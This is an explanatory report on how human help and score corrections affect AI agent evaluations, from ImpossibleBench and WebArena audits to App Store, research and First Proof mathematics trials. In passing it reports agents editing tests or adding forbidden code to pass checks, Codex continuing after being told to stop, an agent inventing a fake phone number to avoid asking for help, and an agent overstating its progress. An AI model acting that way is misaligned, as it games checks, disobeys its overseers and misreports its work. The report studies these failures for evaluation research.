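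In ToolSandbox, an agent carries out tasks on a simulated phone and can earn partial credit. GPT-6 Luna again reviewed about half of the proposed actions. ImpossibleBench gives an agent programming tasks, some with contradictory tests that no honest solution can pass. The intervention in ImpossibleBench was meant to do harm. After a failed submission, the agent received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests.

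| Test and agent | Intervention | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-5 nano | Review of all time and calculation actions | +1.8 score points | −0.2 to 3.8 |
| ToolSandbox, GPT-5 nano | Review only when building a timestamp from a date | +6.9 score points | 1.2 to 12.6 |
| ImpossibleBench, Qwen3.5 Flash | Bad advice after the first failed submission | +3.3 points in rule violations | 0.6 to 6.1 |
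| ImpossibleBench, Qwen3.5 Flash | Bad advice after the fifth | +9.4 points | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| ImpossibleBench, Qwen3.5 Flash | Bad advice when under half of the tests pass | +0.3 points | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| ImpossibleBench, Qwen3.5 Flash | Bad advice when at least 80%, but not all, pass | +5.7 points | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The same advice had very different effects at different moments. The agent was more easily misled when it had nearly finished than when most tests were still failing. The difference between the first and fifth submissions is less certain because their intervals overlap.

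The ToolSandbox results warrant more caution because the researchers estimated effects for 49 groups of actions without adjusting the intervals for the number of comparisons. Even if review had no effect, two or three of the 49 intervals would be expected to exclude zero. For one rare action, converting seconds into hours and minutes, the interval included both substantial harm and substantial benefit. Sawarni and colleagues suggest using such results to choose which kinds of review to test in a separate experiment.

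Their results are weak evidence about expert developers who choose when to step in. The reviewer was an AI model that saw one proposed action at a time and could not restart the run or patch the scaffold. The agents used relatively small models, and a stronger agent might need less help or respond to it differently. Most importantly, the experiment measures the average effect at fixed steps. A developer might intervene only after noticing something missing from the recorded history, such as a resemblance to last month's bug. The effect at those moments could be much larger than the average, or smaller if the developer is overconfident.

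People also disagree about when to step in. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people marked where they would have intervened in agents' runs. Their agreement was 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A result obtained with one developer may therefore not hold for another.

In a future experiment, the developer could ask to intervene whenever help seemed worthwhile, and a coin toss could decide whether to allow it. Comparing scores after allowed and refused requests would show how much that developer's interventions changed the score at the moments the developer chose.

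### Correcting the score after the run

A repair can also change the verdict without changing the run. This gives the agent no extra attempts, but someone has to judge which verdicts were wrong.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks in simulated websites. They ran it with limits of 15 and 25 actions, with and without written guidance on how to do each task. An automatic evaluator scored the runs, and human reviewers then examined every run it had marked as a failure.

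| Setting | Original successes | After human review | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guidance | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 |
| 15 actions, guidance | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 |
| 25 actions, no guidance | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 |
| 25 actions, guidance | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 |

The reviewers changed 47 verdicts in total, an average of about seven percentage points per setting. Typically the agent had given the right answer in an unexpected format, or had made the right change to a website without the evaluator recognising it. Reviewers accepted a correction only if the website's state, the screenshots or the final answer supported it. In one run, the agent entered the dates for a sales report but never ran it. The reviewers left that failure in place, even though the agent had claimed substantial progress in its notes.

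The corrections also changed the comparison between runs with and without guidance. With 15 actions, guidance appeared to make no difference under the original scoring, but it led by three tasks after review. With 25 actions, its lead shrank from eight tasks to six. Even the six-task lead is weak evidence that guidance helps. The agent solved 20 tasks only with guidance and 14 only without it, but it attempted each task once per setting, so ordinary variation between attempts could explain the difference.

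Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their corrections could only raise the score. If the evaluator had wrongly accepted five of the 51 successes in the best setting, the fully corrected total would be 58 rather than 63. Such errors can have a large effect. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grading program that altered the records it was checking, which inflated the success rate from 65.5% to 94.3% and changed the order of the leading agents. The remedy was to replay the agents' recorded actions and grade them again, which avoided mixing the correction with chance differences between runs.

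Gan and colleagues advise evaluators to keep the original score and report the corrected score beside it, with the correction rules and the number of verdicts changed. The original 30.9% is the score to use when comparing the agent with others that only the automatic evaluator has scored, since those agents may have lost successes in the same way. For estimating how many tasks the agent completed, the corrected 38.2% is a better starting point. However, some of the rejected answers were failures for a customer whose software accepts only one answer format.

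## What have real-world agent trials with human help shown?

The calculations so far assume many runs, so one repair changes the score only slightly. Some researchers instead give an agent a single long real-world task, such as running a shop or publishing an app. With one run, a single human action can decide whether the trial succeeds.

Kapoor and colleagues named these trials open-world evaluations in 2026. Typically, the agent works with live users or services on a task that would take a person days or weeks. The researchers run one task or a handful, may step in when the agent gets stuck, and judge the result mainly by reading the agent's logs. A trial need not have all of these features. Such trials are better for finding out what an agent can do than for ranking agents, because results may vary more between two runs of the same agent than between two different agents.

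### The case for clearing obstacles

An agent that could finish a task may still fail because of a CAPTCHA, a limit on requests or an awkward button. In a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, nobody has time to attend to each run, so the agent scores zero on that task. A person overseeing a single trial can clear the obstacle and see what the agent does next.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend this to give early warning. If an agent can do something today under favourable conditions, many agents may soon do it routinely, and the institutions affected need time to prepare. The obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues call "incidental" overlap with the failures METR calls "spurious", but here a person usually deals with them while the agent is still working.

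They admit that this help makes it hard to separate what the agent accomplished from what people did, so a headline about a successful trial can exaggerate the agent's autonomy. They accept this problem because the help gets the agent past obstacles, and they ask researchers to record when, why and how anyone stepped in.

### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues' first trial tested whether an agent could build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The trial focused more on the publishing process than on the programming. The agent had to sign the app digitally, put a privacy policy on a public web page, complete Apple's questionnaires and deal with Apple's reviewers.

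The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold for long tasks. The researchers gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. This preparation took about eight hours of work and $50.

The evaluators told the agent that it was being tested and would be judged on how often it relied on unnecessary help. They also told it that it could freely hand over some jobs, such as CAPTCHAs, because they feared it might otherwise avoid asking for help even when it should. They checked on it once a day in case it had stalled.

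Before the main run, the team rehearsed the whole setup in two dry runs that did not count towards the result. These exposed several bugs in the scaffold, but the team stopped them before submission to avoid filling Apple's queue with test apps. The agent later made two errors, both concerning the part that the team had not rehearsed.

In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple took ten days to approve the app. The agent checked for news every five minutes, and the waiting cost about $975, compared with $25 for building and submitting the app.

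Partway through the wait, without being asked to save money, the agent began delegating the checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. If an operator had made the checks less frequent, the team would have saved money but might never have seen the agent cut costs on its own.

The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and one of its App Store screenshots has obvious formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the trial did not test how the agent would respond to a rejection.

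#### The five interventions

Kapoor and colleagues describe the help in a footnote in an essay version of their paper. They do not number the interventions, but their description suggests this list.

| What a person did | Why | Charged to the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a two-factor login prompt | Apple blocks simulated clicks on such prompts | No |
| Logged in to the Apple developer account | Apple's login requirements | No |
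| Restarted OpenClaw | It had crashed | No |
| Approved the app's release | Apple's policy requires a person to do this | No |
| Reminded the agent that it already had login details | The agent could not find them | Yes |

The researchers counted only the reminder against the agent, because Apple's rules or the test equipment had made the other help necessary. The agent had asked for help while monitoring the review, and a team member suggested reusing the earlier login details and dealing with the two-factor prompt. Instead of logging in, the agent found a stored access key where it expected one and used it to resume its checks.

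Kapoor and colleagues describe this as a memory lapse rather than a lack of capability, since the agent received no new information and found its own way to recover. It was still right to count the lapse against the agent, because a ten-day task includes keeping track of what it has been given.

The crash, which Kapoor and colleagues excused as a judgment call, is harder to classify. They had chosen OpenClaw partly to evaluate it as a scaffold, and kept close to its default settings so that the results would show what an ordinary user could expect. For that purpose, OpenClaw is part of the system under test, so its crash should count against the system. The restart weakens any claim that someone could leave the system alone for ten days, but it hardly weakens the evidence that the agent can publish an app, because it gave the agent no information about how to publish one.

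#### The invented phone number

The agent entered a fake phone number, one reserved for fiction, on Apple's form, although it could have asked the team for a real one. Apple approved the app, and the researchers found the fake number only when they later read the logs. They suspect that their instructions encouraged this by giving the agent a reason to make as few requests as possible.

The scoring rule rewarded the wrong behaviour. Asking for a number would have added another intervention to the count, with no guarantee that the team would excuse it, while inventing one added nothing. Evaluators who count requests for help should therefore also count facts that the agent made up to avoid asking, and should treat them as the more serious fault. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that a second agent watch the first and report such actions as they happen.

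### Three scores for one run

The result of the App Store trial depends on which help the evaluator counts.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| No help allowed | Failure |
| Count all help | Success with five interventions |
| Count only avoidable help | Success with one intervention |

A total ban on human help would provide very little information about the agent, because Apple's policy made the task impossible to finish without a person. The organisers could make a ban workable by logging in beforehand and ending the task at submission. Losing the login details would then not matter, because the agent did so after submitting the app. If the crash also happened during the wait after submission, the same 45 minutes of work would count as an unaided success.

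Counting all help requires the fewest judgments about blame, so it is useful for comparing this run with a later one. But it gives clicking "approve" the same weight as reminding the agent of something it had forgotten.

The count of avoidable help is closest to what Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know, but it would be two if they had counted the crash against the agent. They also report in the essay that the agent made two errors, one that required intervention and one, involving the phone number, that did not.

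The researchers were worried that spammers might flood the App Store with automatically produced apps. A spammer would have to set the system up only once and would not mind restarting a program or approving a login now and then. For this threat, success with five small interventions is nearly as worrying as success with none. The researchers told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them.

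### What people did in ten other trials

Kapoor and colleagues also surveyed ten trials from February 2025 to March 2026 and gave each a label for the human role.

| Human role | Trials |
|---|---|
| Setup only | Claude Plays Pokémon; AI Village, in which agents pursue goals such as raising money for charity; a web browser by the software company Cursor; office tasks at the research group Epoch AI; a design tool built by OpenAI's Codex |
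| Monitoring | Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop; a C compiler (a program that translates code written in the language C) built by Claude |
| Collaborative | vinext, a rebuilt version of a popular web framework; Andrej Karpathy's automated tuning of a small language model |
| Mixed | Dimitris Papailiopoulos's attempt to train a neural network to work as a computer |

The labels are too coarse to show how much people contributed. Kapoor and colleagues say that Karpathy gave the agent full autonomy to change the model's design and training settings, but they label the work collaborative in their table. Both descriptions may be fair, since Karpathy built the pipeline and the agent made the changes within it.

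The paper's descriptions of Claude Plays Pokémon are hard to reconcile. The text gives it as an example of a trial with human intervention, but the table lists the human role as "setup-only". Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about 80 hours stuck in one part of the game, although most children finish the whole game in about 25. If nobody could step in, that delay shows how the agent performed alone; otherwise, it also depends on how long people chose to wait.

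Kapoor and colleagues conclude that human intervention often determines whether a run succeeds. They also find that almost every published trial lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs, or a report of cost alongside capability. Without a record of help, readers cannot check whether intervention determined the outcome in most of the trials.

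The first of these omissions caused an argument about the C compiler, which cost about $20,000 to build. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared the compiler with what a competent engineer would produce. The researchers had not said clearly whether they were testing the agent's endurance or the quality of the finished software. They need to settle this before they can decide which help is harmless, because restarting a crashed agent has little effect on a test of software quality but matters a good deal in a test of endurance.

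### One agent with ideas, one with encouragement

The trial in *Can You Train a Computer?* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) comes closest to comparing help with no help. The goal was to get a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to run programs in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps to a different line if the result is zero or less. With enough memory, this is sufficient for any program, so a network that learned to carry out the instruction correctly could run programs it had never seen.

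Papailiopoulos gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents could train the network or set its weights by hand, but they could not write the instruction's logic directly into its operation. To pass, the network had to reach 99% accuracy on a series of tests.

In the first round, both agents tried training, failed and then cheated. Codex added ordinary program code around the network until the combination passed the tests. Claude Code replaced part of the network with simple arithmetic. When Papailiopoulos asked whether one of the components belonged in a real transformer, Claude Code replied that it did not. It then built a proper transformer with hand-set weights, which passed every test. The design had four layers, fewer than the nine Papailiopoulos's research group had once needed.

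Kapoor and colleagues summarise this round as a failure by both agents working autonomously. That is accurate if the aim was to train the network, but Claude Code did produce a solution that the instructions allowed. It did so after a human asked a question, so the round was not entirely autonomous.

In the second round, Papailiopoulos helped the two agents differently. Claude Code received 22 messages in one long session. Some were sent because it was breaking the rules again, and others contributed to the design. Papailiopoulos suggested representing numbers as bytes, which cut the network's vocabulary from about 65,000 symbols to 256. Papailiopoulos considers this arguably the most important reason that training worked. The resulting network was correct on more than 99.5% of about 800 tests with unfamiliar programs.

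Codex received about 26 messages, mostly telling it to use a bigger model, train for longer or not give up. Over about 36 hours it produced 27 versions of the network, none of which reached the required accuracy. Codex also kept adding forbidden code even after Papailiopoulos told it to stop.

Papailiopoulos concludes that direction mattered more than encouragement, but would reject the comparison between the agents as confounded if reviewing it as a paper. The agents were different, and they ended up working on different problems. Codex's numbers went up to about 8 million, while Claude Code's network handled numbers only up to about 128. Codex failed because of errors caused by large numbers, which Claude Code's network did not have to handle. The help therefore made Claude Code's task easier as well as improving its approach.

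Papailiopoulos mainly wanted to know whether anyone could train such a network at all, and the trial answers that question regardless of who thought of using bytes. Measuring how much the suggestion helped would take repeated runs with and without it.

### Two runs through Pokémon

In 2025 Joel Zhang, an independent developer, livestreamed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Blue*. During the first run, Zhang changed the scaffold whenever the agent struggled. He then had it play again with the finished scaffold. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives the times for both runs.

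| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Started | March 28, 2025 | May 22, 2025 |
| Scaffold | Changed during play | Fixed |
| Model version | Experimental, March | Preview, May |
| Time to finish | 813 hours | 406.5 hours |

The second run took half as long, even though the agent also went through a difficult optional dungeon it had skipped the first time. Zhang's changes probably helped, but nobody can say by how much, because the two runs used different versions of the model and there was only one run of each kind. The first run's 813 hours also include time the agent spent struggling with tools that Zhang later improved.

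The more useful result is that the agent finished the second run, because a single fixed system completed the game without intervention. The first run had shown that Gemini could complete it together with a developer who kept repairing its scaffold. For the second run, Zhang's earlier patches were ordinary development work done before the test.

But Zhang had developed the scaffold on the same game that the agent then replayed. It included a tool for planning routes and another for solving boulder-pushing puzzles. It also translated information from the game's memory into text, because the model struggled to read the screen. Nobody touched the system during the second run, but it already incorporated what Zhang had learned about the game. A run through an unfamiliar game would show how much of the improvement carries over.

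### Can an agent do open-ended AI research?

In August 2026, the team behind the App Store trial published a much harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave agents the main questions from two research papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading AI conference.

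One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable because the data have changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model, and separate computing credits.

The researchers limited scaffold changes to those that would suit machine-learning research in general. They gave no advice specific to either question, and the original authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches. The team intervened in three ways within these limits.

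| Intervention | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| Patched OpenClaw so that a crashed session would reset and the agent would return to its files | The patch reset the session 5 times in the personality run and 14 times in the data run |
| Extended the deadline from 120 to 144 hours | The personality agent tried a new method for nine hours, and it failed |
| Asked both agents to rewrite their papers more readably | The reviewers still gave 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity |

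The advertised six days therefore include a day that the researchers added during the run, because both agents had submitted papers that their own automated reviewer rated "weak reject", along with lists of what they would do with more time. The extension suited the researchers' aim of measuring the most that the agents could achieve. It would have been a problem if the papers had succeeded, because the team decided on it after seeing the drafts.

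The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in their rented computers. In a survey before the trials, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve.

The research was much weaker. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 ("reject") and the data paper 1 ("strong reject"). The reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents dropped their best ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then wrote at length about negative results. When automated reviews criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of trying a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

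Human help makes this failure more convincing, because the agent failed despite extra time, repairs to its scaffold and a second chance to improve the writing. In the App Store case, where the agent succeeded with help, it is unclear whether it could have managed alone.

The human help in these trials did not include research advice of the kind that mattered in Papailiopoulos's trial, where a researcher suggested a better way to set up the problem. The reviewers objected mainly to the agents' choice of data and experiments, which is where a supervisor would normally step in. The trials are therefore evidence of how agents perform without research advice, and they provide little evidence of what a researcher could achieve by checking on the same agents every morning.

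#### What the dry runs could not fix

The team had held dry runs on the same two questions, using the same model without its extended reasoning. Those agents committed to an approach too early, so the researchers added a rule that an agent should explore for 48 hours before starting to write. A helper agent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. In the main run, the personality agent settled on a method after five hours.

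The researchers also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold using the records of the dry runs. It made broad changes in response to single incidents, and none seemed to solve the basic problems. Dry runs had worked well for the App Store trial, where they exposed bugs the team could fix, but poor judgment about research is much harder to fix with an extra instruction.

Practicing on the same questions later used in the evaluation might also have given the agents an unfair advantage, as with Zhang's scaffold. Allowing only general changes reduced that risk, and since both papers failed, any advantage was too small to change the result.

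#### Was the setup to blame?

OpenClaw could plausibly have contributed to the papers' failures, because the bug that the team patched made sessions crash, and the agent lost some of its working context with every reset. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this affected the results much, because one run had 14 resets and the other had 5, but the two papers failed in similar ways. This is weak evidence, since the runs dealt with different questions and both had resets. The lost context could also help explain why both agents increasingly ignored their instructions, including the page limit.

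As a better check, the researchers ran the data question again with a different scaffold, Codex, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They kept the same limits on time and money and nearly the same instructions. If the agent stopped early, a program had another copy of the model review the paper and then sent the agent back to work. If OpenClaw had been the main reason for the failure, this agent should have done clearly better.

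It did slightly better than the first agent in finding and using real data that had changed over time, where the first had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. Otherwise it made most of the same mistakes. Its experiments were too small and its paper contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

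This makes it unlikely that OpenClaw's bugs alone caused the failures, but the researchers changed the model and the scaffold together, so a weaker model could have cancelled out the benefit of a better scaffold, or the reverse. They also ran the new combination only once, on one question, and spent less time refining it. Both setups shared most of their instructions, including the demand for a finished paper, so changing the scaffold could not reveal a fault in those instructions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that demanding a paper, with no option to abstain, may have led the first agent to write up a negative result.

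The findings are also limited because they describe only two systems, both available in the summer of 2026. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had restricted the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

The people who decided when to help had views on the question being studied. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon improve itself, and that this could influence how they conduct the research. A sceptic might be slower than an enthusiast to rescue a struggling agent. In these trials the team added a day that it could have refused, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted the agents to fail. For future trials, Kapoor and Narayanan would like the core team to include people who disagree with them, who could then take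 part in decisions about help while the agent is still running.

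## When people prompt an AI through a mathematics or programming problem, whose result is it?

In the open-world trials, people mostly helped in visible ways, such as logging in to a website or extending a deadline. Someone helping an AI with a mathematics problem may only type "try again" or choose which of two proofs to submit, and readers won't be able to detect that help from the finished proof.

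In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 35 out of 42. Google's Gemini Deep Think also scored 35, solving five problems perfectly, according to *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Readers cannot tell from a score alone how many attempts a model made or who chose the one to submit. In later tests on olympiad-style problems, Feng and colleagues ran Deep Think only once per problem at each level of computing power, so nobody could pick the best attempt.

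Choosing between answers takes more expertise in mathematics than in programming. At the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams, the judges' software runs each submitted program on test data to determine whether it works. Most proofs have no automatic test, so someone who knows the field has to read them.

### What First Proof meant by "autonomous"

On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof*, a paper with ten questions from their own research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They wanted to know whether AI systems could solve such problems "on their own, without an expert in the loop". They had already solved each question with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but kept the answers encrypted until February 13. Anyone could try an AI system on the questions in the meantime.

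The project's website defined a solution more exactly, as a proof that the AI produced autonomously, without relying on people for any mathematical idea or content, or for help in isolating the core of the problem. The last condition is strict because it rules out help even from a person who can show where the difficulty lies but has no idea how to overcome it.

In their own preliminary tests, the organisers gave each system one attempt per question, although they expected that more prompting would have produced better answers. They asked participants to share complete transcripts if possible, but they set no formal grading scheme and did not present the questions as a benchmark.

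### What OpenAI's staff did

OpenAI used a model that was still in training, so the answers came from several versions of it. The model solved Problems 9 and 10 early on, then Problem 6, and Problem 4 two days after that. OpenAI describes the human supervision as limited and discloses four kinds of help.

| What people did | What it could add |
|---|---|
| Suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts | Another attempt, and a judgement about which of the model's ideas deserved it |
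| Asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented | The location of unclear or weak steps |
| Passed work between the model and ChatGPT | A second check, and tidier writing |
| Chose the best of a few attempts on some problems | A better chance of submitting a correct proof |

OpenAI believes that at least five of its ten proofs, for Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, are probably correct. It first counted Problem 2 too, but withdrew that claim after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It acknowledges that this "fast sprint" was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. The prompts it published are examples meant to simulate what staff typed, not a full transcript, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the five successes depended on help.

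*The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, an essay by a colleague of one of the organisers, says the suggested retries were strictly against the project's rules. Google's team, which also took part, thought the challenge had no clearly defined rules. Recommending a particular strategy looks like a breach under the website's definition, since it tells the model which mathematical idea to pursue. The definition does not mention choosing between finished proofs.

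### Retries, comments and choices

Saying "try again" after every answer gives the model only another attempt, whose value depends on how much its results vary. Saying it only after a wrong answer also tells the model that the answer was wrong, which can reveal which side of a yes-or-no question to prove. In a later First Proof round, one system tried to prove that a certain mathematical structure did not exist, when it did. A "try again" from someone who knew the answer would have pointed the system in the right direction.

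An expert's comment can reveal more. The referees in that round noticed that AI systems often wrote out the routine steps carefully and glossed over the hardest ones. In one proof about a randomly changing system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it held only *almost* everywhere, so there could be exceptions. The proof depended on this point, and a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate. A reviewer who asked "Why does this hold everywhere?" would have contributed no method, but would have helped the model isolate the core of the problem by showing it exactly where its proof broke down.

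In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), the Google team, think a result could still count as autonomous after a reviewer asks for clarification, if the team publishes the transcript and observers agree that the reviewer added no mathematical content. But they admit that only an expert would know which weak points to ask about.

A person who chooses between an AI's finished proofs adds nothing to the proofs themselves but can raise the score considerably. The Google team interpreted the First Proof rules as allowing this, but warned that it offers a potentially huge advantage unrelated to the AI's own capability. The team's entry includes enough detail to estimate that advantage.

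### Aletheia's six solutions

Google's entry, Aletheia, is an agent built on Gemini. One part writes a proof, another checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the agent reaches a limit. The team pasted in the ten problems unchanged and didn't ask Aletheia to clarify or improve anything. They then used one fixed prompt to have Gemini check each answer and write it up.

The team ran two versions, A and B, on different underlying models. Experts then assessed the proofs.

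| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No answer | No answer |

Version A solved four problems and version B solved five, with three in common. The team chose one preferred answer per problem and reported six solved, acknowledging that it drew on its own expertise to choose. Choosing by coin toss would have given an expected score of 3 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.5, so human selection added about one and a half problems, even though no human worked on the proofs.

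Two members of the team also solved Problem 10 with the public version of Deep Think by manually combining the best parts of several outputs. Their solution was as efficient as Aletheia's and took much less computation to find. Human judgement replaced some of the extra computation Aletheia had used, and the team does not call the result strictly autonomous.

By their own assessments, Google and OpenAI solved eight of the ten problems between them, all except Problems 1 and 3. Both count Problems 5, 9 and 10 as solved. Google's six solutions are better evidence of what an AI can do alone, because its people intervened at only one point and published what both versions had written.

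### The organisers take over the testing

According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, it was sometimes hard to tell after the first round how much an AI had done by itself and how much mathematicians had guided or coaxed it. The organisers therefore ran the second round themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in February and "near-guaranteed" in June.

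Each of four systems received ten new problems in one file and had 24 hours to return its answers, with no further interaction. The organisers launched the systems on their own cloud account and published the code, logs and referees' reports. They accepted only public AI models and software that called such models.

OpenAI entered GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt for all ten problems. In it, OpenAI asked for a complete and rigorous proof with careful citations, and told the model to "work very hard" and not to return until it had finished. This is encouragement too, but OpenAI wrote it before anyone had seen an answer and included no information about any particular problem.

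The third round, in October 2026, used similar rules. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) allowed one attempt per question and introduced negative marks for wrong answers, so each system had an incentive to decide for itself whether its proof was good enough to submit. Siege, a set of instructions and tools that Anthropic provided for its Claude Opus 5.5, withheld five answers. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), it got three of the ten problems right. The same source gives four for the academic system MerLean and none for Humanize, which used an open-weight model (one that anyone can download).

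The two best systems in October had also been the best in June, in earlier versions.

| System | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model, called directly | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |
| ProofCouncil, academic software that calls several models | 6 of 10, for $3,186 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |

ProofCouncil relied mainly on OpenAI's models but called them many times. Its higher scores suggest that software can take over some of the checking and retrying that OpenAI's staff did by hand in February. In October, ProofCouncil cost about 52 times as much as using OpenAI's model directly. First Proof (2026) raises the concern that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

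#### The missing Problem 6

Even with no one prompting the systems, the organisers had to deal with equipment failures. In June, errors in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil with no answer to Problem 6. The organisers recorded no submission, although they thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have produced an essentially flawless proof. GPT-5.5 Pro passed the same problem on a separate retry, a second chance that ProofCouncil, built on the same model, did not get.

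According to First Proof's October announcement, ProofCouncil solved nine problems, two more than in the previous round. That implies it solved seven in June, but the published June verdicts include only six passes. The seventh is probably the missing Problem 6. If so, First Proof credited ProofCouncil with a proof that nobody has seen.

### Grading who did the mathematics

In February, Feng and colleagues on the Aletheia team proposed a way to describe human and AI contributions, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Each result gets a letter for autonomy and a number for mathematical importance.

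| Grade | Where the core mathematics came from | Google's example |
|---|---|---|
| H | People, with minor help from AI | A paper on algorithms in which AI sharpened one estimate |
| C | People and AI, both essential | A paper for which Aletheia suggested the strategy and people worked out the proof |
| A | AI, without essential human intervention | A paper calculating constants called eigenweights |

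The numbers run from 0 (suitable as a student exercise) through 2 (publishable research) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). The eigenweights paper is rated A2. People wrote its final text, but Aletheia produced all the mathematics.

The team also proposed a "human-AI interaction card", which lists the human prompts and AI responses in order and links to the full text. Its card for First Proof has four entries: the problems, Aletheia's answers, the fixed checking prompt and Gemini's response.

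*Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026) is fairly easy to grade because it includes a table of where its ideas came from. A mathematician chose the object to study, and the AI system Co-Scientist formalised it and suggested directions and several key proof ideas. The mathematician also supplied or substantially repaired the arguments on one question, about how a quantity behaves for large numbers. Both contributions were essential, so the letter is C. The number should come from experts in the field.

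Erdős Problem 728, a question left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, is a harder case. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem that AI is recognised to have solved autonomously. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Harmonic's AI system Aristotle. Aristotle then ran again using a response from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and produced a new formal proof two days later. Boris Alexeev ran it once more to simplify the result.

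If people only passed text between the two systems, the letter should be A. But somebody decided to continue after the first proof and to bring in a second system, and an interaction card would have to show what prompted those decisions. The human role is clearer in *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), where the AI system AxiomProver received only the statement of a theorem and returned a proof that the proof checker Lean had verified, so nobody had to pick out a correct answer from many wrong ones.

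The A rating doesn't reflect the work of picking out the good solutions. In December 2025 Google ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems listed as open, and it returned 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of them and found that 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Feng and colleagues give their new solutions from this set an A because people corrected only minor inaccuracies. That rating fairly describes who wrote the proofs, but someone without the mathematicians' expertise would have had 200 candidate solutions and no way to tell which ones, about one in 15, correctly answered the intended question.

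The results OpenAI released in October 2026 raise the same problem on a larger scale. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 372 results. Only ten came with the prompts used, so outsiders could not fill in an interaction card for the other 362.

### Does "try again" contain any mathematics?

People who credit the AI point out that a generic prompt could accompany any problem. It contains no lemma, method or hint, and someone who knows no mathematics could type it. On this view, asking a model to work hard is like giving a student more time, and the proof is still the student's own.

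The opposing view is that the person helps by knowing when to send the prompt and when not to, which takes skill. Someone who accepts a correct proof and sends back a flawed one has recognised the difference, which the model failed to do. A badly timed prompt can also do harm. In experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, some agents abandoned correct answers when software interrupted them.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different prompts. OpenAI's June prompt was the same for every problem, so it belongs to the system under test, like a recovery script written before a run. In February, OpenAI staff based their suggestions on what they had read in earlier attempts. To find out how much human timing helps, a team could compare an expert who chooses when to ask for a retry with software that always asks for the same number of retries and picks the answer itself.

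In the October round, at least one system solved each of the ten problems with no human input, which shows that these systems often no longer need a person to decide when to retry. This does not settle who deserves credit for February's proofs, because the models had improved and the problems were different.

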